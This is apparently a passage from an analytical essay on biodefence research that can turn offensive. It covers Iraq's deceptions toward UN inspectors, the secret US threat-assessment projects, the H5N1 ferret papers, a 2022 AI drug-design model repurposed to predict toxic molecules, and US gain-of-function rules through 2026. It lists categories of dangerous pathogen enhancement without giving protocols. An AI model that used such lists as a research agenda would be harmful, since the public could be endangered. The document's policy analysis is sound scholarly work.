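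American investigators learned much of this after Japan's defeat in 1945 and gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their data. The data went to American scientists who were then working on weapons themselves. A Soviet court published evidence about the unit in 1949, but American officials dismissed it as propaganda, and the public did not widely recognise what the unit had done until the 1980s.

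### Fallback in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme and said that a laboratory at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, was for inspecting food and diagnosing contamination.

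The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, reports that Iraqi officials removed documents, decontaminated and renovated buildings, and prepared cover stories before the first biological inspectors arrived in August 1991.

As soon as the inspectors came, Iraq changed its account and said it had done biological research "for defensive military purposes" at Salman Pak until the autumn of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Admits to Germ War Tests* (1991). The Iraqis said they had kept quiet because the world would have misconstrued the research. But according to a declassified American paper on GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department website, Iraq admitted to a defensive programme when it became obvious that the UN would inspect the site.

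Iraq maintained for almost four years that its biological research had been defensive. The United Nations *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995) recounts that Iraq formally declared in 1992, and again in March 1995, that ten people had run a very small defensive research programme between 1985 and 1990. Iraq later said that ten people had been working on biological weapons at the end of 1985, so it had apparently applied a true figure from the programme's first year to the whole period.

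Iraq later said that its government decided in 1974 to acquire biological weapons. The first programme achieved little and closed in 1978. The second began in 1985, reached field trials in 1988 and was producing agents in bulk by 1989. Iraq built its main production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert between March and December 1988, without foreign contractors who might have revealed its purpose. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq took over a civilian vaccine plant to make more agents and began filling bombs and missile warheads.

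### How the inspectors found out

The inspectors suspected early on that Iraq was hiding something. *U.N. Team Confirms Iraq's Biological Arms Capability* (Aita, 1991) quotes their leader, David Kelly, as saying that Salman Pak could have made "vast quantities" of biological agents, although the team had found no direct evidence of weapons. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, reports the inspectors' unanimous view that the research would logically have included planned development and production, perhaps at a site they had not yet identified.

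Inspectors visited Al Hakam in September 1991. Iraq said the plant was for making vaccines or microbial protein. The inspectors noticed air-defence units, bunker-like buildings and a weak economic case for the products. But their samples tested negative, and the plant had so few safety barriers that they assumed it couldn't be producing dangerous pathogens. Iraq continued to use Al Hakam as a civilian plant until 1995 and expanded it.

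Purchasing records eventually showed that Iraq's account was false. Former suppliers told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered large quantities of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and Iraq could not credibly account for all of them. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme and bulk production, but still denied having made weapons.

On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Nine days later Iraq withdrew its latest biological weapons declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM as the UN inspection body, later put the number of bombs at 157. On 20 August Iraqi officials directed UNSCOM to a locked chicken house on Kamel's farm, where inspectors found more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about nuclear work.

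UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) records that in August 1991 Iraq acknowledged that the results of its biological research could serve both offensive and defensive purposes. Iraq first admitted that it had been trying to make weapons on 1 July 1995, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The two accounts are compatible because the 1991 acknowledgement conceded only that the research was dual-use, which is true of much honest biodefence.

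Iraq then made a version of the deterrence argument. Its officials sometimes described the chemical and biological weapons as a last resort in case of a nuclear attack on Baghdad, and sometimes as a way to counter a larger army. The United Nations report found that some documents, together with the known deployment of Iraq's long-range missiles, pointed to plans for surprise attack.

### The security dilemma in biology

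Iraq's explanation also appealed to fear of an enemy, as did the justifications for the wartime British and American programmes. In a security dilemma, each side's preparations increase the other's fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when defence has the advantage, states content with their position can protect themselves without seriously endangering others. Malet and Rogers doubt that this works for biological weapons, because defence and attack need so much of the same research.

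They argue that the Convention's exception for defensive research therefore allowed competition between the superpowers to continue. Each had to assume that the other would exploit the latest technology, including genetic engineering, so each thought it needed more research to keep up.

Ishii toured research facilities abroad and concluded that every major power he visited was developing biological weapons, although the United States was not. He was already promoting such weapons in Japan, however, so the supposed foreign programmes may have been more a way to win support than his actual reason.

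Malet and Rogers also mention Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, who wrote that his group became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to produce. If he was telling the truth, public warnings alone had created an attention hazard.

Malet and Rogers's argument is weakest for the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to expand and might have done so whatever the United States did. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for molecular biology, which had suffered badly under Stalin, and promising new weapons was a good way to get it. The treaty had no inspections, so a country that cheated could hope to be the only one with a modern arsenal. The timing also weakens the argument, since the great Soviet expansion came after the Americans had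 given up their weapons. If the Soviets had mainly been reacting to American capabilities, they would probably have slowed down.

The security dilemma could still explain the Soviet expansion if Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. But he joined the Soviet programme in 1975, after its leaders had decided to expand it, so his account is better evidence of what its scientists believed than of why the expansion began.

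Both explanations could be partly true. American biodefence probably made it easier for Soviet scientists to believe that they were in a race, and it gave Soviet officials a justification to offer them. But this does not show that less American research would have led to fewer Soviet weapons.

### Why proven programmes are a biased sample

These cases show that a government can describe its work as defensive while developing weapons, and that the description may be sincere, misleading or plainly false. But they can't show what share of defensive programmes turn offensive. Historians study these programmes because they produced weapons, and pay much less attention to programmes that only make vaccines and detectors.

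Of the five countries, only Britain and the United States clearly moved from defensive concerns to offensive work. Biopreparat's weapons work and Unit 731 were offensive from the start, as was the Iraqi programme that Iraq's government later called defensive. Nobody has a reliable count of sincere defensive programmes, so the share that became offensive is unknown. For example, two cases would be 10 percent of twenty programmes, or 4 percent of fifty.

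There may also have been more weapons programmes than have been proven. Investigators learned about the Japanese and Iraqi programmes after military defeats, and about much of the Soviet one as the state was collapsing. Between 1991 and 1995, UN inspectors visited a vaccine plant that Iraq had used for weapons work and concluded that it was legitimate. They learned about the weapons work because Iraq disclosed it. A country that never loses a war or suffers a serious defection might hide weapons work at a similar plant indefinitely.

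Accusations are weaker evidence than proven cases. From 1988 onwards, the American government named nine countries as having offensive programmes, and it later raised the number to thirteen, without publishing its evidence. Leitenberg found that its estimates then fell by a quarter to a third from their 2001 peak. Koblentz writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity before the 2003 invasion proved wrong. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) reports that inspectors found no evidence of such work resuming after 1991. Iraq had lied for years about its old programme, which made its later denials hard to believe even though they were true.

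The time it took to expose these programmes is also a biased measure. Iraq's claim that its programme was defensive lasted four years and the Soviet deception lasted at least fourteen, but the sample excludes any programme that is still secret, however long its government has hidden it.

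## Making a threat in order to assess it

In September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed that the American government had secretly built models of biological threats to study them, and was planning to make a real one. The projects were called Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson. Officials told the reporters that the research copied the major steps a state or terrorist would take to create a biological arsenal, and that it was meant to help them understand the threat.

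Enemark cautions that these three reporters seem to be the only public source on the projects. However, officials confirmed much of their story the day it appeared and corrected part of it, so outsiders can compare the two accounts.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

Clear Vision was a CIA project that ran from 1997 to 2000. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet bomblets, miniature bombs that release germs, and it wanted to know how much damage one might do. It asked its spies to find or buy an original. When they failed, it built a replica, and the military contractor Battelle tested how well the replica spread a harmless substitute for germs under different atmospheric conditions. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.

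President Clinton's staff learned of the project after it had started, and some doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer led a review by several departments, which concluded that the project did not violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Officials reopened the question after the tests and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA still insisted the work was lawful because its intent was defensive, but it ended the project during Clinton's last year in office.

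Intelligence officials also stressed that nobody could have used the device as a weapon. That is a better defence than good intentions, because Article I makes no exception for delivery devices with a peaceful purpose. But the article covers "equipment" as well as weapons, and the replica must have kept the parts that spread the germs for the tests to be of any use.

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Bacchus in 1999 and 2000. It assembled a small production plant in the Nevada desert to find out whether a terrorist could do the same without the American or other governments noticing. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke described the purpose slightly differently to reporters on 4 September 2001. She said the staff were studying "signatures", signs that could reveal biological activity, and that she believed this was for detection (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*,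 2001).

Measuring the signs that reveal a plant would help intelligence agencies find real ones. Showing that such a plant is easy to build mostly helps persuade people that the threat is real, and it would encourage a terrorist for the same reason. It therefore matters which of these the agency mainly wanted, but the two accounts leave this unclear.

Enemark calls the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable". The plant produced only a small amount of surrogate, which the treaty's paragraph on agents plausibly allows, but he thinks the plant itself might count as banned equipment. This objection seems weaker than the one to Clear Vision, because the treaty bans equipment designed for hostile use and the builders used commercial equipment designed for other purposes. Enemark could reply that the plant as a whole was designed for hostile use.

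Clarke described Jefferson as a broad programme that had existed since 1997, although people often use the name for a single anthrax experiment. Its staff studied the scientific literature and consulted others so that new chemical or biological weapons would not take the United States by surprise. Details of the programme's work were secret, but its existence was not.

Russian scientists reported in 1997 that Russia's vaccine did not protect hamsters against an anthrax strain they had modified. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against this strain. The Russians repeatedly promised to send the strain but never did, so the CIA drew up plans to copy it. The agency hesitated because it had no report that an adversary was trying to turn the strain into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency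 took over the project.

Clarke said on 4 September that scientists had not made the strain, and that the Pentagon intended to go ahead after more legal reviews and briefings to Congress. Enemark writes as if the scientists did make it.

Clarke argued that the Convention allows "small quantities of a known agent" for defensive study. When a reporter asked how small, she had no figure, though Enemark reports a planned limit of one gram. Article I allows types and quantities that a peaceful purpose justifies, and does not mention small quantities or known agents. Enemark thinks the experiment would probably have been allowed on a fair reading, since its purpose was to prepare for a threat that already existed.

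A reporter also asked whether Russia had complied with the Convention when its scientists made the original strain. Clarke replied only that the United States had raised its concerns about biological weapons with Russia. The question was awkward for her because the Russian scientists had said their experiments were peaceful, and the Pentagon was asking other countries to accept a similar assurance about the copy.

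James Leonard, the Convention's American negotiator, told Miller and colleagues that research on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, but that scientists should do it openly. He called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". That judgment is hard to reconcile with his view that the treaty was never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, unless he thought a bomblet without a fuse was not a delivery device.

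Clarke defended the secrecy by saying that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defences. But when a reporter asked about the newspaper's disclosures, she said she didn't think they had harmed the programme. If she was right, the government could have declared the projects in advance and kept only the technical details secret. Former Clinton officials said that the Pentagon never reported the Nevada plant even to the White House, and that nobody briefed the president on any of the projects.

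### The dispute over a new biodefence centre

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security set up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick. One part would study biological threats, and another would help investigators trace attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* records that officials described NBACC as four centres in 2003, three units in 2004 and two components in 2005.

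On 9 February 2004 the centre's deputy director, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, described its plans at a Defense Department pest control workshop in Florida. His slides listed 16 subjects for the threat unit, including the genetic engineering of pathogens, new means of delivery and red-teaming. He summed up the unit's tasks in seven verbs, from "Acquire" to "Disperse".

The slides were on the workshop's website until at least April. *Biodefense crossing the line*, by Leitenberg, Leonard and Richard Spertzel, made its charge in its title and drew attention to the slides. By then the link no longer worked, although unofficial copies survived. The three were hard to dismiss as outsiders because Leonard had negotiated the treaty and Spertzel had worked at the Army's main biodefence laboratory and then for UNSCOM in Iraq.

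Enemark thought Korch's verbs would describe an offensive programme equally well. He also found a 1998 Pentagon report that called two of the tasks, stabilising agents and dispersing them, proliferation concerns. He is right about the verbs, but they don't specify quantities. A laboratory that tests a detector also has to acquire a microbe, grow it, store it and release a little of it in a sealed chamber. Korch's plans for new means of delivery are much harder to defend, because the treaty unconditionally bans delivery devices designed for hostile use.

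According to *Bioweapons*, Alan Pearson's 2005 review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Leitenberg, Leitenberg argued that the total level of activity was more worrying than individual projects, and that a project's intent was hardest to judge when the work was classified. Okutani likewise attributes part of the controversy to a lack of public information about how officials decided what threat research they needed and how they carried it out.

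The government argued in its defence that it had to keep ahead of its enemies. Penrose Albright, an assistant secretary at Homeland Security, said in April 2004 that officials were very worried about pathogens modified to resist vaccines or escape detection. Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran the department's threat analysis office, promised that the centre would not make organisms more harmful just to explore hypothetical threats. But he said that if validated information indicated that somebody might have made such an organism, the centre might have to evaluate whether it was feasible and whether American countermeasures would work.

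Parker's rule is good and much narrower than Korch's list. Tucker replied that even if the centre followed it, the work could worsen the security dilemma, because rivals might start similar research to keep up and their own programmes might gradually become offensive. Parker's exception also depended on information that could be classified, so only people with clearance could tell whether the centre was following the rule. Tucker noted that each agency was responsible for checking its own compliance with the treaty.

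The centre did open, and in 2020 its scientists published experiments on how sunlight affects the survival of the coronavirus in air. The results were clearly useful to public health officials. But the survival of microbes in air was also on Korch's list, and American officials had cited similar publications as a reason to suspect China. The published work doesn't show how much of the rest of the list the centre carried out, or whether it ever used Parker's exception.

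### The Pentagon–NIH agreement of 2026

A more recent dispute concerns who pays for biodefence. In early August 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, signed an agreement with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Edwards (2026), in *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures*, reports that it allows NIH to transfer money to a Pentagon office for developing medical countermeasures. Representative Rosa DeLauro made the agreement public on 3 September. In her press release, *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, 2026), she accused defence officials of trying to divert billions of dollars from medical research.

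Under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, the Pentagon office will award contracts and grants for drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment to counter pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIH has the final say on products for civilians, and the Pentagon on products for troops. The phrase "threat assessment" appears in a clause about developing technology for detection and protection. The clause does not define the phrase or mention making agents. The agreement therefore looks like conventional protective work, very different from Clear Vision.

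DeLauro's objections were about money and secrecy. She said the Pentagon already had its own programmes for countermeasures and did not need NIH funds, according to Common Dreams' *'Outrageous': Pentagon Secretly Working to Divert Billions From National Institutes of Health*. An administration spokesperson answered that the deal would help agencies respond together to emergencies such as the recent Ebola outbreak. *Inside the DoW’s Raid on NIH Funds* (Donovan, 2026), a critic's newsletter, calls the possible transfers "effectively unbounded".

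The NIH institute that is party to the agreement had been moving away from biodefence months earlier. Van Beusekom (2026), in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*, reported in February that staff had been told to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website, and that the institute was likely to give both subjects lower priority. The agreement could move such work towards the military even if the science stays the same.

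Foreign analysts may notice that the Pentagon office responsible for this biodefence work is also responsible for nuclear deterrence. Enemark argued in 2006 that a close association between biodefence and existing military programmes could make outsiders nervous. NIH must also make data and new products from civilian research available for the office's biodefence work. Robert Kadlec, who heads the office, has said that the United States fully complies with its treaty obligations (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). Military management is only a weak sign of offensive intent.

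### The argument in four premises

Advocates of threat assessment rarely set out their whole argument in one place. To justify making a threat, they need something like these premises:

1. An adversary could make the threat.
2. Making it teaches defenders something they could not learn more safely.
3. Defenders can turn the lesson into a countermeasure in time.
4. The product neither escapes nor provokes rivals.

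Tucker and Leitenberg gave reasons to doubt that terrorists could acquire a biological weapon. Tucker considered known terrorist efforts crude and thought states were unlikely to help. He wrote that no state had ever given terrorists a finished biological weapon, and that a state that did so would risk retaliation and lose control of the weapon. Leitenberg pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also put a major effort into biological weapons and failed. Bacchus does little to answer this objection, because Pentagon experts built the plant. They succeeded with commercial equipment, but a cult might still fail with it.

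One reply is that states are adversaries too. Soviet engineers had designed the bomblet and Russian scientists had reported making the anthrax strain, so an American laboratory did not need to prove that either was possible. This is a good argument for copying existing threats but a much weaker one for inventing new ones, where the defender's own success may be the only evidence that an adversary could succeed.

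Even when a threat is real, defenders can often study it more safely. An article in The New York Times (2008) argued that most research on tests, vaccines and treatments that work against several agents does not need deadly microbes until its last stages. In 1989 Colonel Huxsoll, the Army laboratory commander, called it "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies. Enemark adds that an attacker could modify a pathogen in so many ways that preparing a specific defence against each modification makes little sense.

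The Jefferson experiment is a good test of this objection, because no safer method would have answered the question. The Russian result concerned a different vaccine, and a drug that works against many agents would not have shown whether the vaccine the Pentagon was giving its soldiers worked against this strain. Officials had tried to get a sample before they planned to make one. Waiting a little longer would probably not have helped, because although a Russian institute applied for an export licence in August 2001, Tucker reported three years later that Moscow was still refusing to share the strain.

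The case for Clear Vision is weaker on the third premise, that defenders can turn the lesson into a countermeasure in time. The CIA's spokesman said the agency's laboratory work had helped it assess intelligence, but he named no countermeasure that came from it. Jefferson could have shown that the vaccine failed, but the Pentagon would then have needed a new one, which usually takes years to develop. Tucker preferred to invest in a faster response. He cited SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, for which scientists quickly identified the virus and developed a diagnostic test and a candidate vaccine without having made the virus in advance.

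Enemark points out that SARS was in some ways an easy case, because nobody had designed the virus to escape detection or released it in many places at once. An attacker might do both, and research done in advance could then save time that a rapid response could not make up. Such research can also produce treatments. University researchers who repeated the Australian mousepox experiment found that a combination of antiviral drugs protected mice. Countermeasures can also include detection, and the signatures from Bacchus could have helped a government find a bioweapons plant before anyone used its product.

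The last premise is the hardest to establish, because it requires confidence about both insiders and foreign governments. Tucker thought the expertise behind the 2001 anthrax letters suggested a sender with experience inside American biodefence. The FBI later concluded that an Army biodefence scientist had sent them, though he died before prosecutors could charge him. Enemark worried that other countries might reproduce pathogens first made in America to develop their own countermeasures, which would put the same pathogens in more laboratories.

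Defenders of the work can reply that a gram of bacteria in a secure laboratory adds little to the world's stocks, and that the predicted outcry never came. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found little response abroad to the 2001 disclosures, although the Acronym Institute (2001) lists an Associated Press report that the anthrax plan worried Russians. But the muted response is weak evidence that the projects provoked nobody. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosures and drew diplomats' attention away from them, and a government that responded by starting its own secret research would not have announced it.

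### An illustrative break-even rule

The premises are matters of degree, so a simple calculation can help show how they trade off against one another. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that, over some fixed period:

- *a* is the chance of an attack with the threat if nobody does the work
- *D* is the share of the harm from an attack that the resulting countermeasure prevents
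- *d* is the amount by which the work raises the chance of an attack through provocation
- *l* is the chance of a leak that does as much harm as an attack and that the countermeasure does not soften

Take the harm from one attack without the countermeasure as one unit. Without the work, the expected harm is *a*. With the work, the chance of an attack rises to *a* + *d*, but each attack does only 1 − *D* of the harm, and leaks add *l*. The expected harm is then (*a* + *d*)(1 − *D*) + *l*. The work pays only if this is less than *a*, which simplifies to:

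*aD* > *l* + *d*(1 − *D*)

The left side is the harm the countermeasure prevents in attacks that would have happened anyway. The right side is the harm from leaks plus the remaining harm from provoked attacks.

If *a* is 1 percent, *D* is 20 percent and *d* is 0.1 percent, the benefit is 0.2 percent and provocation reduces it by 0.08 percentage points, so *l* must stay below 0.12 percent. Over 10,000 repetitions of the same period, there would be 100 attacks without the work and 110 with it. Each of the 110 would do 80 percent of the harm, for a total equivalent to 88 full attacks. The work would save the equivalent of 12 attacks, and 12 leaks would cancel that gain.

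Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumptions | The chance of a leak must stay below |
|---|---|
| *a* = 1%, *D* = 20%, *d* = 0.1% | 0.12% |
| The countermeasure prevents 40% of the harm | 0.34% |
| The countermeasure prevents 5% of the harm | No value works |
| The chance of an attack is 0.1% | No value works |
| Provocation adds 0.25% | No value works |

In the last three cases, the work is not worth doing even if the laboratory is perfectly secure. So a government that defends such work only by describing its locks and background checks has answered just part of the objection.

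The rule leaves out money and assumes that the alternative is to do nothing. If the government could instead buy broad-spectrum drugs or faster vaccine production, *D* should count only the harm that the threat work would prevent and those measures would not. The rule is also too strict in one respect, because a countermeasure might reduce the harm from a leak as well as from an attack. If it worked equally well against both, the limit on *l* in the first case would rise from 0.12 to 0.15 percent.

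### Why nobody knows the numbers

Estimates of *a* range from almost zero to certainty. Leitenberg called a terrorist attack with a biological agent "an event of extremely low probability". Pearson thought Leitenberg was probably right for the time being, but that the chance might be higher than Leitenberg believed. Pearson also found that most public threat assessments simply assumed an attack would happen at some unspecified time. There have been too few attacks to settle the matter. The rule also requires the chance of an attack with the particular threat the laboratory makes, which must be lower than the chance of any biological attack and could be far lower for a pathogen that exists nowhere else.

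An estimate of *D* depends on future events. Scientists can test a vaccine in animals, but the harm it prevents in an attack also depends on how fast doctors recognise the disease and how many people they reach. If nobody has made the threat yet, scientists don't know beforehand whether their work will lead to any countermeasure.

The value of *d* is hard to estimate because it depends on decisions that foreign governments keep secret. Even with defectors' accounts, historians can't say how much American biodefence influenced the expansion of the Soviet programme. An agency that keeps its own work secret may also make leaks less likely but rivals more suspicious.

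*l* is hard to estimate from experience because the tolerable chance of a leak is so small. By a standard rule of thumb, about 2,500 comparable projects would have to finish without a serious leak before anyone could be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 0.12 percent per project. No public record covers close to that many projects, and a thief who copied a file or took a vial might leave no trace.

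## Published research justified by preparedness

An attacker would have had to steal the results of Clear Vision or Jefferson. But many scientists who study dangerous pathogens work in universities and public institutes and publish their findings. They defend the riskiest experiments much as the Pentagon defended its secret ones, as preparation for future threats.

A published result can help an attacker by showing that something is possible, by narrowing the search, or by supplying a method. Knowing that something is possible removes the fear of spending years on a project that can't work. After Hiroshima, for example, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work.

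A paper can save a team time by narrowing its search, even if it contains no instructions for making anything. If one of 1,000 candidates works and a team can test one a week, the team would need almost ten years on average to find it. A paper that ruled out all but ten candidates would cut this to less than six weeks. A published method helps less skilled teams most, because they could not have worked it out themselves.

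Defenders use the same information, but not every defender needs all of it. A government may fund a vaccine once it knows a threat is possible. Laboratories that monitor wild viruses need to know which mutations to look for, and only scientists who repeat the experiment need the method. An editor can therefore often remove the method without much harm to defenders, but removing the mutations would make the paper far less useful for surveillance.

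### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams reported making versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. NIH funded both. H5N1 rarely infects people and does not spread easily among them, but about 60 percent of those with confirmed infections had died. Some virologists thought the virus would never become a pandemic threat, and the teams wanted to find out whether it could.

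The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Officials considered giving the full papers only to vetted scientists, but found no workable way to do it. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay.

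The board reviewed revised versions of both papers in March and voted in favour of publishing them, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, though Fouchier first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government.

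Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government released two documents with new rules in February 2013, the month after the work resumed.

Supporters say the papers showed governments that they could not dismiss H5N1, identified mutations for surveillance laboratories to watch for, and helped officials decide which strains to make vaccines against. The first claim is the strongest, since the experiments settled a disagreement among experts.

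The surveillance claim is more doubtful. Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, pointed out that laboratories sequenced too few wild viruses, too slowly, to catch a dangerous one before it spread. A mutation that matters in one strain may also do little in another. When H5N1 reached American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists checked its genes for known signs of adaptation to mammals, but they knew several of those signs from other research. It is hard to name an outbreak that anyone stopped because of the ferret papers. The case for Clear Vision had the same weakness, since it also assumed that defenders could turn what they learned into a countermeasure in time.

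Critics also worried about laboratory accidents, which cutting details from a paper would not prevent. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated in 2014 that ten laboratories doing such work for ten years would have a nearly 20 percent chance of at least one laboratory infection, assuming about two infections per thousand laboratory-years. Most such infections would probably not start a pandemic, but the estimate was based on ordinary accidents in well-run laboratories and did not depend on theft or terrorism.

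### Forty thousand molecules

In 2022, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, published hazardous research that involved no laboratory experiment. The company used an AI model to design possible medicines, and normally set it to avoid toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to a conference on how new technology might affect arms control. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues set the model to search for toxic molecules instead.

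In less than six hours, the model produced about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold for predicted toxicity. Some were known nerve agents that were not in its training data. The team made none of the molecules and did not check whether a chemist could make them. They published an account of the exercise but withheld the list. They wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

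The main objection to treating this as a serious danger is that a list of molecules that a model predicted to be toxic is far from a weapon. An attacker would still have to find a molecule that a chemist could make, obtain the ingredients, survive making it, and deliver it. With 40,000 candidates and no way to tell which predictions are right, the list might even be less useful than the nerve agents that governments have known about for decades.

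"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" seems to have been hazardous mostly because it showed that an ordinary commercial drug-design tool could also design toxic molecules, which may have given some readers the idea. The researchers say they had not considered this misuse themselves until they were invited to discuss it at a conference. The paper also warned other drug designers and suggested practical responses, including ethics training and restricted access to such models.

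The researchers could perhaps have made the same point by asking the model for thousands of molecules with an unpleasant but harmless property, such as a bitter taste. That would have shown how easily someone could redirect the tool, but it probably would have attracted much less attention. Making a warning safer may therefore make it less persuasive.

### American rules from 2004 to 2025

The American government has tried to catch risky biology before the experiment starts. The National Research Council's 2004 report, which biologists usually call the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance. They would:

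- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful, or make a harmless one harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species it infects
- help it evade detection
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

The National Research Council committee wanted reviews and did not propose a ban. It thought that the distinction between legitimate research and research that governments might justifiably prohibit "cannot be made a priori, stated in categorical terms". The government created the national advisory board that the committee recommended, and the board later handled the bird flu papers. But it had no routine power over experiments, and it saw the ferret studies only after the scientists had finished them.

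Later policies changed both the research they covered and what happened to it:

| Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Seven kinds of effect, in work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins | Funding agencies review their projects |
| 2014 policy | The same effects and agents | Universities and other institutions review them too |
| 2017 guidance | Enhancing pathogens that could cause a human pandemic | The health department reviews projects before funding |
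| 2024 policy | Broader categories of agents and experiments | Institutions review, with extra federal review for pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes with any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | Agencies refuse funding, or send less certain cases for review |

The 2012 policy came out the day before the board voted to publish the ferret papers. In 2014, accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories prompted the government to stop funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and added another layer of review, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

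The COVID-19 pandemic then made the dispute much more political. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reprinted news report, attributes the overhaul to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the new policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and extended to threats to crops and livestock. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, called the policy "a big and important step forward".

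Agencies had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. He gave them 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

NIH carried out the suspension in June through its *Implementation Update* (2025). According to the main terms quoted in a University of Maine notice, NIH would end support for such work by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest until the new policy was in place. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some researchers welcomed tighter control, but several experts feared that the order's vague wording would also stop useful, low-risk studies.

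### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), is dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that seeks, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences".

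The new policy's seven outcomes are making an agent more harmful; undermining immunity or vaccination; making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect; making it more stable or easier to spread; changing the hosts or tissues it infects; making a population more susceptible to it; and creating or reviving an extinct agent. These repeat the seven effects in the 2012 policy almost word for word. But the 2012 policy applied them to 15 agents and required a review, while the new one applies them to any biological agent and can forbid the work.

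The outcomes alone would cover a lot of routine virology. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test drugs, which changes the hosts it infects. The condition about society therefore has to exclude most ordinary research. It covers serious damage to health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and the definition expressly allows for an information hazard.

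An experiment could therefore be too dangerous because of what readers could learn from its publication. The Australian mousepox virus did not endanger people, but the paper pointed to a way around vaccination. Under the new definition, an official could plausibly count that as a consequence for society, although the policy does not specify how much an information hazard must contribute to an attack to be significant.

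Research that only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, with the same possible harm to society, is in a separate category. Agencies may fund it if a new independent review body finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the policy, research has this potential if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not define what counts as a substantial risk.

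If experts put the chance that an experiment makes a virus more transmissible at 2 percent, that may be non-trivial, so the project would go to review. At 60 percent, the project would presumably lose its funding. At 15 percent, the text doesn't make clear which rule applies, and two careful committees could reach different answers.

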